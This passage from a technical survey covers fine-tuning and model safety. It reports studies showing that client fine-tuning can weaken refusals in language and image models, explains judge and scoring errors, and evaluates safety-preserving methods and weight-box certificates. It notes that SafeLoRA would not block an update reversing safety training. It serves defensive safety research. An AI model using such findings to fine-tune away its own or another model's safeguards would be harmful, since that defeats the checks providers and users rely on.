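Clients who fine-tune through a provider's online service have less control over such tests. When Fraser and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini this way, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the benchmark's requests asked for political persuasion, and they had to leave those requests out. The results also suggested that OpenAI was applying extra safety measures during or after fine-tuning, which makes it hard to know whether the weights themselves had become less safe.

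### When safety recovers, and when judges are wrong

Three of the same researchers contributed to a later study that found a less uniform pattern. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests should use the versions of a model that clients would choose, usually those that do best on the client's task. They fine-tuned four models on five datasets, including school mathematics, science questions and yes-or-no reading questions, and tested each version on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources.

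Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data and less common after that. By the last pass, when accuracy on the client's task was usually highest, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Qwen-4B, which had started with harmful answers to 27% of the prompts, was safer on average. Only the smallest model, Llama-1B, ended up more harmful on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers.

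In the earlier study, by contrast, scores stayed high or kept rising with more training. The difference may be partly due to how the studies judged answers. Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model complied with a request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly used Llama Guard, a model that classifies the content of answers as safe or unsafe. A model can respond to a harmful request with safe general information, which counts as compliance but not as harm. When the later study applied both methods to Llama-1B fine-tuned on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first and last training passes while compliance rose.

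Judges can also mark useless answers as harmful. One of the datasets consists of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. After training on it, the Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. An answer of "B" doesn't help anyone commit a crime, but Llama Guard marked many such answers as unsafe. The harmfulness score of the most accurate Qwen-8B version was 35.8%, compared with 6.8% for the original model. A lender that trained a model to answer only "approve" or "refuse" could get a similar false alarm.

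Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always checking whether the answers are coherent. They checked this using perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. They also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the client's task, so that the test matches how people will use the model.

The choice of prompts can determine whether a fine-tuned model appears safer or less safe than the original. After training on school mathematics, Llama-8B was safer than the original on one of the four sets of harmful prompts and less safe on another, according to the same judge, so a client could truthfully report either result. For the same reason, a statistical test for a shift in behaviour can only detect changes that appear in the model's responses to the test's prompts.

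### Medical, legal and financial models

The studies so far mostly used general or school-level data, while many clients fine-tune for a profession. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on healthcare, legal or financial data, with three seeds for each combination. One model, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 harmful requests before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could not fall. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the share of harmful requests that the other two did not refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points across runs with normal and deliberately misleading training data. The largest average rise was from 1.5% to 11.8%, for Gemma-2 trained on normal healthcare data.

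An earlier version of the study reported that Llama 3.2, after training on legal text, failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests. The scoring program had missed many refusals because it recognized phrases such as "I can't" only with a straight apostrophe, and the fine-tuned model often used a curly one. After Paramkusham corrected the program, the figure fell to 10.2%, 1.7 percentage points above the original model's.

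Measurements of medical models generally show some loss of safety:

- *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in Japanese over three turns of conversation. Two medical models scored lower than the Qwen3 models from which their developers had made them. The score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the models with 8 billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 for those with 32 billion.
- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. Of the models it compares with their originals, UltraMedical became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe.

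These results are consistent with Paramkusham's modest average, because the medical benchmarks use prompts from the field where the client will deploy the model, whereas Paramkusham used general harmful requests. A general safety test may not include the requests that matter most to a hospital or a lender. Training on medical questions rewards a model for answering in situations where it may sometimes need to refuse.

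### Image generators

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards in image generators. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 methods that stop these models from producing nudity, violence and other unwanted content. They applied each method to Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned the model on harmless images, and then used prompts designed to bring the unwanted content back.

After full fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, the methods' robustness scores ranged from 0.149 to 0.980, where a higher score means that less harmful content returned. LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning for six of the methods but more for four. Ten of the 11 methods scored higher after fine-tuning on medical images than on ordinary photographs, so specialised fine-tuning was not always worse than general fine-tuning.

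Image quality improved after fine-tuning for all 11 methods, and the images usually matched their prompts better, so these measures alone would not reveal a loss of safety.

The robustness scores are more useful for ranking the methods than for judging how much harm returned. Each score is 1/(1 + exp(Δ)), where Δ is the change in a harmfulness score that runs from 0 to 100. No change gives a robustness of 0.5, and a rise of only 2 points gives 0.12, so a very low robustness score can reflect a small increase in harmfulness. Some of the scores also seem inconsistent with the formula. A method called SalUn had a harmfulness of 0.2 before fine-tuning, so its robustness could be at most 0.55, even if its harmfulness fell to zero, but its listed score is 0.726.

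### Methods for preserving safety

Several methods try to let a client fine-tune a language model without weakening its refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which corrects the weights after ordinary LoRA training. It needs two earlier versions of the model, from before and after the provider's safety and instruction training. The difference between their weights defines a "safety subspace". SafeLoRA finds the part of each LoRA update that lies within this subspace, called the projection. If the projection differs too much from the original update, SafeLoRA uses the projection instead.

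For example, suppose a model has two weights and safety training changed only the first, so the subspace is the horizontal axis. A client's update of (4, 3) projects onto that axis as (4, 0). The cosine similarity between the update and its projection is 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. An update of (3, 4) projects to (3, 0), with a similarity of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, SafeLoRA would leave the first update alone and replace the second with (3, 0). The client would lose whatever the model had learned through the change to its second weight.

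For each model and method, the table shows the most accurate version that Vishnubhotla and colleagues obtained. Each cell gives accuracy on the client's task, followed by the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer.

| Model and task | Original model | LoRA | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, school mathematics | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% |
| Qwen-8B, school mathematics | 44.4% / 6.8% | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% |
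| Llama-1B, science | 26.1% / 9.4% | 55.4% / 10.8% | 47.4% / 8.3% |
| Qwen-8B, science | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% |
| Llama-8B, yes-or-no questions | 72.0% / 5.1% | 90.8% / 7.8% | 90.7% / 10.0% |

SafeLoRA improved both figures in the second row and worsened both in the last two. Across all 16 combinations of model and task, it lowered the harmfulness score in 11 and raised it in five. Choosing the safest SafeLoRA version instead of the most accurate one gives better safety scores, but those scores somewhat overstate its safety because the same prompts were used to choose the version and to test it.

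SafeLoRA gives no certificate because it restricts the direction of a change in the weights without bounding the change in the model's answers. The safety subspace contains the exact reverse of safety training. In the two-weight example, if safety training moved the first weight by +5, an update of (−5, 0) would undo it, and SafeLoRA would not change that update because it lies in the subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce this exact update, but SafeLoRA does not rule it out. The related methods SaLoRA and AsFT also give no certificate. SaLoRA is designed to preserve the model's internal signals on a set of safety prompts, and AsFT keeps each training step close to the safety direction, but neither restriction proves anything about the answers to other prompts.

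A newer method, SPECTRA, repairs the fine-tuned model without further training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, build on evidence that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to one direction in its internal signals. They find this direction, r, by subtracting the original model's average signal on harmless prompts from its average signal on harmful ones, and then checking which of several candidates best controls refusals. They also identify the subspace in which the outputs of a chosen layer of the fine-tuned model are largest on harmful prompts. If W is a weight matrix in that layer and Π projects onto the subspace, the repaired matrix is

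W′ = W + α r rᵀΠW,

where α sets the strength of the repair. An input that used to produce the output h now produces h + βr, with β = α rᵀΠh. The layer therefore pushes the model towards refusal in proportion to how strongly h points in the refusal direction within the harmful subspace. Harmless prompts should produce a small β and change little.

Chhabra and colleagues tested the method on publicly available models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows the share of harmful requests in each model's field that the model failed to refuse, and the change in the share of 1,000 harmless requests that it wrongly refused. SafeMERGE is a rival method that selectively merges layers from different models.

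| Model | Harmful requests not refused, before → after SPECTRA | Change in wrong refusals, SPECTRA | Change in wrong refusals, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 points | +14.4 points |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 points | +19.1 points |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% → 7.0% | +0.1 points | +13.7 points |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 points | +11.2 points |
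| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 points | +16.4 points |

The wrong refusals matter because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests. Most of the improvements are large, but the finance test has only 142 requests, so the change from 8.5% to 7.0% is a difference of two requests. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the strength of the repair and the size of the subspace for each model, and a client would have to do the same.

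The formula for β is a theorem about the output of one matrix. It does not guarantee that later layers will turn the push into a refusal, or that every harmful prompt will produce a large β. After the repair, all five models still answered at least 5% of the harmful requests in their field.

Simpler methods can make models refuse less often. Paramkusham tried three ways of adding general safety data to the fine-tuning, and none made the two safety-trained models refuse more often on average. Mixing the safety data with the client's own raised the share of unrefused requests by an average of 9.6 percentage points. When this method was used with ordinary financial data, Gemma-2's share was 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% across three seeds, so a client who tested only the first would have concluded that the method worked. The safety data probably caused the increase, because it consisted mostly of helpful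 answers and contained few refusals. Training Gemma-2 on that data alone raised its share of unrefused requests from 1.5% to 24.5%.

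## Can a provider certify in advance which changes are allowed?

SafeLoRA and similar methods restrict how fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, but nobody has proved that the restriction keeps the model's answers acceptable. For smaller models, a provider can sometimes publish a region of weight settings before release, along with a proof that every setting in the region keeps the certified property. Clients can then choose any setting in that region. For the first toy loan model, with its two other weights held fixed, the region was all values of the constant above −7.5.

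### Safe updates and the largest safe region

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues extend this idea to neural networks. They call a way of updating a model δ-safe if, for every dataset D′ that a client might use,

E_P[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ.

Here M(θ, D′) is the change that the client's training makes to the original weights θ. As in the definition of a locally invariant domain, φ is the penalty for bad behaviour and P is the provider's population. If φ counts wrong decisions and δ is 0.15, the updated model must be right at least 85% of the time.

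Ordinary training is not δ-safe, because a client could choose data that teaches the model to refuse everyone. But any training method becomes δ-safe if the client adds a projection, which moves the trained weights to the nearest point inside a locally invariant domain, T. The property holds for all weights in T, so the projected model keeps it regardless of how the client trained.

The provider looks for the domain T with the largest size |T|, measured, for example, by volume. If one domain contains another, the best model for the client in the larger domain is at least as good as the best in the smaller one.

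Searching over regions of every shape is intractable, so in practice the provider uses a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Projecting onto a box only requires clamping, which means resetting any weight that has passed a limit to that limit.

### Checking every setting in a box

A box contains infinitely many weight settings, so the provider cannot test them one by one. Interval bound propagation instead replaces each weight with the interval between its limits and calculates the range of possible outputs.

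The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) gives the applicant at (2, −1) a score of 2. If each weight can move by up to 0.5, the first weight lies between 2.5 and 3.5 and contributes between 5 and 7 to the score. The second weight lies between 3.5 and 4.5 and contributes between −4.5 and −3.5. The score therefore stays between 0.5 and 3.5, so every model in the box approves the applicant. More generally, moving each weight by up to r changes the score by at most r(2 + 1) = 3r, so the approval holds for any r below about 0.67.

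Suppose the lender's fine-tuning moves the weights to (3, 5). With a limit of 0.5 on each weight, clamping gives (3, 4.5) and the lender loses half of its change. Yet this applicant would also have been approved with weights of (3, 5), which give a score of 1. The box excludes those weights because a square box wide enough to include them would also include (2, 5), which gives a score of −1.

In a neural network, the same calculation runs layer by layer. Each layer multiplies and adds the intervals it receives, then applies its activation function to both ends. This works for activation functions that never decrease as their input rises. The final layer gives a range of scores for each class. For a test case with a known answer, the certifier compares the lowest possible score for the right class with the highest possible score for each of the others. If the right class's score is still higher,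 every model in the box gets that case right. The share of test cases that pass is a lower limit on the test accuracy of every model in the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that the calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

The limit can be too pessimistic, because each case may fail at a different weight setting. For example, a second applicant at (−1, 1) scores 1 under the original weights. If each weight can move by 0.7, the setting (2.3, 4.7) refuses the first applicant and (3.7, 3.3) refuses the second. Neither applicant passes the check, so the method cannot guarantee any approvals. Yet every setting in the box approves at least one of them.

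A robustness certificate must cover changes to the input, and intervals can include these too. If each of the first applicant's two inputs can change by up to 0.1, the approval is safe only while each weight moves by less than about 0.43, compared with 0.67 when the inputs are fixed.

### Enlarging the box

A wider box gives clients more freedom but a weaker guarantee. Suppose the provider tests the linear classifier on four applicants. The first applicant's decision is safe if every weight moves by less than 0.5, and the thresholds for the other three are 0.67, 1.67 and 3.5. Limiting each weight's movement to 0.4 guarantees all four decisions, a limit of 0.6 guarantees three, and a limit of 1 guarantees two.

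Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues let the provider choose the lowest acceptable accuracy and then search for the largest box that meets it. They look for limits α that make the following quantity large:

L(α, λ) = |T(α)| + λ(δ − average of φ_IBP over the sample).

Here φ_IBP is the worst-case penalty that interval bound propagation gives for each case, and λ sets how heavily breaking the accuracy requirement counts. The search alternates between adjusting the limits and λ. When the worst-case accuracy is too low, λ rises and the box shrinks. When it is higher than required, λ falls and the box can grow. Accuracy changes in jumps, which gives the search no direction to follow, so it uses the probability that the model assigns to the right answer instead. The final certificate uses true accuracy.

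The search can give each weight its own limits. In the linear example, if the first weight can move by r₁ and the second by r₂, the approval is safe as long as 2r₁ + r₂ is less than 2. The box with the largest area has r₁ just under 0.5 and r₂ just under 1. Its area is about 12% larger than that of the best square box, and it lets the lender move the weights almost to (3, 5).

But the largest box isn't always the most useful. The search can gain a lot of volume from weights that barely affect the output, while leaving almost no room for the weights a client needs to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found in one test that the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that worked best for the next task had appeared early. They therefore save several boxes during the search, and the client can use whichever gives the lowest error on its own data.

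### Why the certificate needs fresh data

The provider tests the box on a sample of cases, so to get a guarantee for the whole population it must subtract a margin, given by Hoeffding's inequality, from the pass rate. If 88% of 10,000 cases pass the worst-case check, then with 95% confidence every model in the box is right at least 86.8% of the time. One margin is enough for infinitely many models because the check gives each case a single result, pass or fail, for the whole box.

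This reasoning requires the provider to fix the box before drawing the sample. The search widens the box until some of the cases it uses are about to fail, so those cases are more likely to pass than new ones. The provider therefore needs three separate samples: one to train the model, one to shape the box and one to certify it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that the evaluation data must be held out during training, but their pseudocode uses the same dataset to train the model and compute the box. A provider that followed the pseudocode literally could publish a guarantee that is too high, and clients could not easily notice.

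Saving several boxes also increases the margin of error. If the provider certifies ten boxes on the same 10,000 cases and wants 95% confidence in all ten guarantees at once, the margin rises from 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

### Other ways of setting limits

Boxes of weights appeared earlier in research on continual learning, in which a model should learn a series of tasks without forgetting the old ones. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called InterContiNet. After training on a task, the method starts with a large box around the weights and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy within it is high enough. Training on the next task must keep the weights inside that box and produces a smaller box within it, so the guarantees for earlier tasks still hold.

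The user balances freedom to change the model against protection of its accuracy by choosing what share of its current accuracy to guarantee. In one experiment, the model was 95.3% accurate on its first task, so a setting of 95% guaranteed that accuracy would not fall below about 90.5%. A setting of 5% guaranteed a minimum of less than 5%, but accuracy on the first task still stayed above 90%. The guaranteed minimum can thus be far below the accuracy a client will usually see.

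Wołczyk and colleagues calculate their guarantees on the training data but acknowledge that the model may behave differently on new data. Their method, InterContiNet, also excludes batch normalisation, because they cannot predict how its running averages will change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add the correction for sample size and search for the largest box instead of any valid one. On two handwritten-digit tasks, their search took 13 seconds, compared with 52 for InterContiNet. They found that InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed to almost nothing. Wołczyk and colleagues had seen less of a problem, because their model could still learn at the end of a series of 20 tasks.

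The guarantee can greatly reduce accuracy. On a series of photograph tasks, InterContiNet averaged 72.6% accuracy when the model was given the task each image came from. A method that trains the new model to give outputs similar to the old one's, but offers no guarantee, averaged 93.0%.

Intervals can also protect properties that must hold for every input in a given set. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) studies a network that predicts human movement for a robot and keeps learning during use. To verify that its predicted speeds and accelerations stay within a reasonable range, Wei and Liu replaced the weights with intervals and verified the resulting interval neural network. The proof covers each updated network until a weight leaves its interval. After that, the tool has to build new intervals.

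The average checking time fell from 11.6 seconds to 0.4, partly because Wei and Liu also reused the way an earlier check had divided the inputs. The share of inputs that the tool could verify fell only from 93.70% to 93.14%. But the intervals allowed changes only about five times as large as the largest one seen in a single training step. A client's fine-tuning usually takes many more than five steps, and the tool would verify fewer inputs with wider intervals.

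A provider can also limit the outputs of a network's neurons instead of its weights. In Pham and Sun's *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024), the certificate lists a lower and an upper limit for each neuron's output across all the inputs that a property covers. Retraining penalizes outputs that break these limits and adds some examples generated from the certificate. If an output still breaks a limit, the method tries to loosen that limit without invalidating the proof. If that fails, it adjusts the weights.

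This allows large changes to the weights as long as their effects cancel out. Pham and Sun report that it preserved every verified property, including robustness and individual fairness, on all the models they retrained, while existing methods often failed to. But the client has to use Pham and Sun's training procedure and check the neurons during training, whereas with a box of weights it can train however it likes and then clamp the weights to the box.

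| Method | What has limits | What the guarantee covers | What the client does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Each weight | Average accuracy on the provider's population | Trains freely, then clamps |
| Wołczyk and colleagues | Each weight | Average accuracy on the training data of each earlier task | Trains inside the previous box |
| Wei and Liu | Each weight | Every input in a given set | Rebuilds the intervals when a weight leaves them |
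| Pham and Sun | Each neuron's output | Every input that a property covers | Uses a special training procedure |

Weight limits can also protect advice that a lender has already given. A lender might give a refused applicant a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to approval. If the lender retrains its model before the applicant returns, the advice may no longer work. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses intervals to find advice that remains valid for every model within a stated distance of the current one.

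For example, the linear classifier refuses an applicant at (0, −0.5). Raising the first input to 0.7 gives a score of 0.1, just enough for approval, but a small change to the weights could reverse the approval. Raising the input to 1 gives a score of 1, which stays at or above 0.25 if each weight moves by up to 0.5.

### Which layers the experiments covered

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on two image datasets and two language tasks, and certified accuracy in all of them. They certified a complete network in only one case.

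| Task | Weights the box covered | Weights kept frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST (handwritten digits) | All layers of a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer | None |
| Split CIFAR-10 (photographs) | The classifier at the end | The encoder, ResNet18 |
| Hate-speech detection | One linear layer | The whole language embedding model |
| Multilingual sentiment | One linear layer | The whole language embedding model |

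Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five pairs, which the model learns one pair at a time. In the hardest version, the model must choose among all the digits it has seen so far, without being told which pair a digit belongs to. The method was competitive in accuracy with methods that offer no guarantee, though its average accuracy fell as the number of tasks grew. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

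On the photographs, the method succeeded most clearly at telling animals from vehicles as new kinds of each appeared. It was consistently more accurate than its rivals, but the minimum accuracy it guaranteed was lower than the accuracy the rivals actually achieved. A client that cared only about measured accuracy on the old tasks might therefore see little value in the guarantee.

In the hate speech task, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using models from companies such as OpenAI and Voyage AI. They trained a linear layer on one collection of comments, computed a box for it, and fine-tuned it on five other collections. Staying in the box sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new collection. In the sentiment task, they adapted a classifier trained on English reviews to other languages. With several of the embedding models,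 results were comparable to those of elastic weight consolidation, a common method that penalises changes to important weights but gives no guarantee. In both tasks, they obtained useful lower limits on accuracy for the original data.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe these results as the first evidence that such guarantees can work in real applications of large language models. That is true only in a narrow sense, because the box covered a classifier applied to a language model's output and allowed no changes inside the language model. If the embedding supplier released a new version, the certificate would no longer apply, even if the linear layer stayed the same.

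A linear layer is also the easiest kind for interval bound propagation. Each class's score uses its own weights, so a single setting of the weights can give the right class its lowest score and the others their highest. The check on each case is therefore exact, and the combined result is pessimistic only because it counts together cases that fail at different settings.

### Knowing something about the client's task

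A provider can make the box more useful if it has a few examples of what the client wants to do. In the linear example, suppose the provider knows that the lender needs to change only the second weight. It can then freeze the first weight at 3 and still guarantee the approval for any second weight from 2 up to just under 6. The earlier box allowed the second weight to vary only between 3 and 5.

On split MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used examples from the next task to estimate which weights that task would need, and froze the rest. Average accuracy on the second task was 73% with this method, compared with 20% with an ordinary box. The method worked best when it froze 82.5% of the weights. Without examples from the next task, they could freeze only the weights that mattered to the old task, and accuracy reached at most 39%.

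The 73% result is the best of seven settings, and it varied between runs with a standard deviation of at least 15 percentage points. Freezing 80% or 85% of the weights gave 64% to 67%, but freezing 95% gave 7% or less. A provider that misjudges the setting could give its client a box that is almost useless for the new task.

The examples affect only the shape of the box. The provider still certifies the box on its own population, so the guarantee holds even if the client later does something else. But to benefit, the client has to share some data before the provider computes the box, and the provider may need a different box for each kind of client. A downloaded model with thousands of users would more likely come with a few boxes for common uses.

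### Guarantees without sampling

If the provider can list every situation that matters, it can check them all, which makes the guarantee certain instead of 95% likely. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) did this for agents that learn by trial and error to move around a small grid. In one game, Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes in the ice. For every square next to a hole, the researchers listed the safe moves.

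The network gives each possible move a probability, and the agent takes the most likely one. Suppose k of the moves are safe and their probabilities sum to S. The most likely safe move then has a probability of at least S/k, and no unsafe move can have a probability above 1 − S. If S is greater than k/(k + 1), S/k is greater than 1 − S, so the agent must choose a safe move. With two safe moves, a total above two thirds is enough. Anisimov and colleagues used interval bound propagation to find a box of weights in which this condition holds at every listed square, and clamped the weights to that box after each training step.

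They then trained the agent on a new layout with different holes and tested it again on the old one. The table shows averages over ten runs on a 4 × 4 grid.

| Training on the new layout | Dangerous squares in the old layout where the agent moves safely | Safe attempts at the old layout | Success on the new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
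| Clamping to the box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two columns differ so much because one unsafe square on the agent's usual route can ruin almost every attempt. The guarantee did not reduce performance on the new layout, but the task was small and the network's input identified the layout, which makes it easier to keep old behaviour separate from new. In a second game without that information, clamping again preserved safety and earned as much reward on the new task as unrestricted training. On a larger 8 × 8 lake, performance on the new layout fell slightly.

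The proof covers only the holes in the old layout. It does not guarantee that the agent will avoid the new ones, or that the box contains a model that can do the new task. It also holds only if the agent always takes its most likely move. An agent that picks moves at random, weighted by their probabilities, could still make an unsafe one.

### Deep networks and language models

Interval bound propagation becomes less precise as networks get deeper, because it treats related signals as if they were independent. Suppose a neuron's value can be between 1.4 and 2.6, depending on the weights. The next layer makes two copies of it, and the final score is the first copy minus the second, plus 1. The true score is always 1, but the interval calculation allows one copy to be 1.4 while the other is 2.6. It therefore gives a range from −0.2 to 2.2 and cannot rule out a negative score.

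These errors accumulate from layer to layer, and a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore expect the search to give early layers much narrower limits than later ones. In a deep network, the early layers may be effectively frozen, even though the client is formally allowed to change them. The model would then have little room to learn a different internal representation, which a client may need for data such as a new language or a new type of image.

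Boxes also exclude many harmless changes. In the linear example, adding t to the first weight and 2t to the second leaves the score of the applicant at (2, −1) at exactly 2, however large t is. A box that limits each weight to a change of 0.5 allows this only up to t = 0.25. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) look for such combinations of changes in neural networks and find large regions in which a network's outputs on a given dataset stay almost the same. In one small network, the weights could typically move about 300 times further in these directions than in random ones before the outputs changed noticeably.

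This suggests that a certifier could give clients much more room to change the weights by using regions of a different shape. The weights can move any distance along some of the directions Lanzillotta and Hofmann describe, provably without harm on the given data. For most of the others, they measured how far the weights could move along a sample of directions, which doesn't prove that every point in the region is safe. A provider would also need an argument to extend the result from the dataset to a population.

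For changes to a language model's weights, researchers have tried a simpler region, a ball around the original weights. If the model's behaviour has a safety margin m, and moving the weights by a distance d changes that behaviour by at most L × d, then every model within m/L of the original is safe. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, applied this check to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a LoRA adapter of 147,456 weights. It accepted 35.2% of the safe changes and is designed never to accept an unsafe one.

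That guarantee depends on L, which Scrivens estimated for the full adapter. If the true L is twice the estimate, the true safe distance is half the calculated one, so the check could accept unsafe changes. Scrivens obtained an unconditional guarantee only for systems with 17,408 or fewer adjustable weights.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) derives a similar limit on how much fine-tuning can change the rate of unsafe answers, but does not estimate L. The paper explicitly describes its result as being about staying close to the original model, not as a safety certificate. L may be very large, and there may be no usable L if the model always picks its most likely next word, because a tiny change in the weights can switch that word and alter everything that follows. The limit also applies in both directions, so a client that starts with an unsafe model and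 stays close to it cannot make it much safer.

### What the region does not cover

A client that replaces the head leaves the certified region, because the provider's proof covers only the original set of outputs. The image experiments avoided this by giving the network outputs for all the classes from the beginning. With LoRA, if the provider's box covers the original weight matrices, the client has to add its adapter to them before clamping. The clamped change will usually no longer be low-rank, so the client has to store a full set of weights instead of a small adapter.

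Each property also needs its own proof, because a box that protects accuracy may contain models that are less robust or less fair than the original. For a parity gap, the provider could calculate the lowest and highest approval rates for each group across the box. If the rates range from 55% to 65% for men and from 50% to 62% for women, no model in the box can have a gap of more than 15 points on that sample. A client that wants several guarantees has to stay in all the boxes, so each weight must stay within its tightest limits. This leaves less room for learning, and the chances of error in the separate certificates add up.

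Like any certificate for the provider's population, the box guarantees nothing about the lender's own applicants. Clamping can make the model worse for those applicants if serving them well requires a larger change to the model than the box allows.

The box can also allow harmful changes that affect only the client's applicants. Suppose none of the provider's applicants applied by post. The weight for postal applications then has no effect on the certified accuracy, so the search can give it a very wide range. A lender could fine-tune its model to refuse every postal application without leaving the box.

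## Can an old proof be reused for the fine-tuned model?

A client has to certify its fine-tuned model if the new weights fall outside a certified region or the provider never published one. Because the old and new weights are similar, the client may be able to reuse some of the provider's work. It could reuse a search strategy, such as a useful way of dividing the problem into cases, or a proved fact about the old network. A poor search strategy only wastes time, but a fact that is no longer true can produce a false certificate, so the client needs a separate argument that any reused fact still holds.

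### Proof by cases

Many verification tools work on networks whose neurons use ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off. Once a tool has determined which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check.

Suppose a network gives an applicant the score 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and approves anyone with a positive score. Interval bounds treat the two neurons as independent. Since each can output 1, the bounds give a lower bound of −0.5 on the score, and the verifier cannot prove approval. It then considers two cases. If x is zero or more, the second neuron outputs 0 and the score is 1.5 − x. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the score is 1.5 + x. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the verifier certifies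 approval for the whole range.

This method is called branch and bound. The tool calculates bounds for each case and splits any case it cannot settle, until it has proved them all or found a counterexample (an input that breaks the property). The splits form a tree, with the original question at the root and the settled cases at the ends of the branches. The method is complete, so with enough time it always reaches the right answer. But n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so the running time depends heavily on which splits the tool chooses.

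### Starting from the old tree

If fine-tuning changes the score to 1.5 − 1.2 ReLU(x) − 1.1 ReLU(−x), the tool can skip the original question and start with the two cases, where the lowest scores are now 0.3 and 0.4. If the 1.2 were 1.6, the tool would find a counterexample at x = 1, where the score is −0.1. The two cases cover every x whatever the weights are, so starting with them cannot cause the tool to miss a failure.

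*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, a tool built on this idea. IVAN also removes splits that improved the bounds too little in the old proof, judging each split by the worse of its two resulting cases. When it removes a split, it also deletes one of the two subtrees below it. The remaining cases still cover every input, and IVAN splits them further if it cannot settle them for the new network. In a worked example with four neurons, starting from scratch requires analysing nine cases, reusing the old tree requires five, and reusing the pruned tree requires three.

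The new network must have the same neurons in the same arrangement. A model fine-tuned with LoRA meets this condition once the client has added the adapter to the original matrices.

The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than verification from scratch, so a figure below 1 means IVAN was slower. The first two changes are quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. The others are random changes to every weight.

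| Network | Neurons | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
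| Photographs, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The reported average speedup for quantised image networks is 2.4 times. The largest was 43 times, for a property that took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN, because pruning had cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28. Easy properties took slightly longer with IVAN than from scratch, but they account for little of the total time. IVAN also settled up to four properties per network that the ordinary tool could not settle within the time limit.

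With larger changes, the old splits no longer suit the new network, and most of the benefit was gone when the weights changed by 5%. Ugare and colleagues argue that changing every weight by 2% alters a network more than fine-tuning usually does, but they did not test any fine-tuned networks. Fine-tuning pushes the weights in directions that change decisions, while random changes partly cancel out, so these percentages may not apply to fine-tuning. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a later method that estimates whether each part of the old tree needs more splitting and, if so, how much.

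### When only the last layer changes

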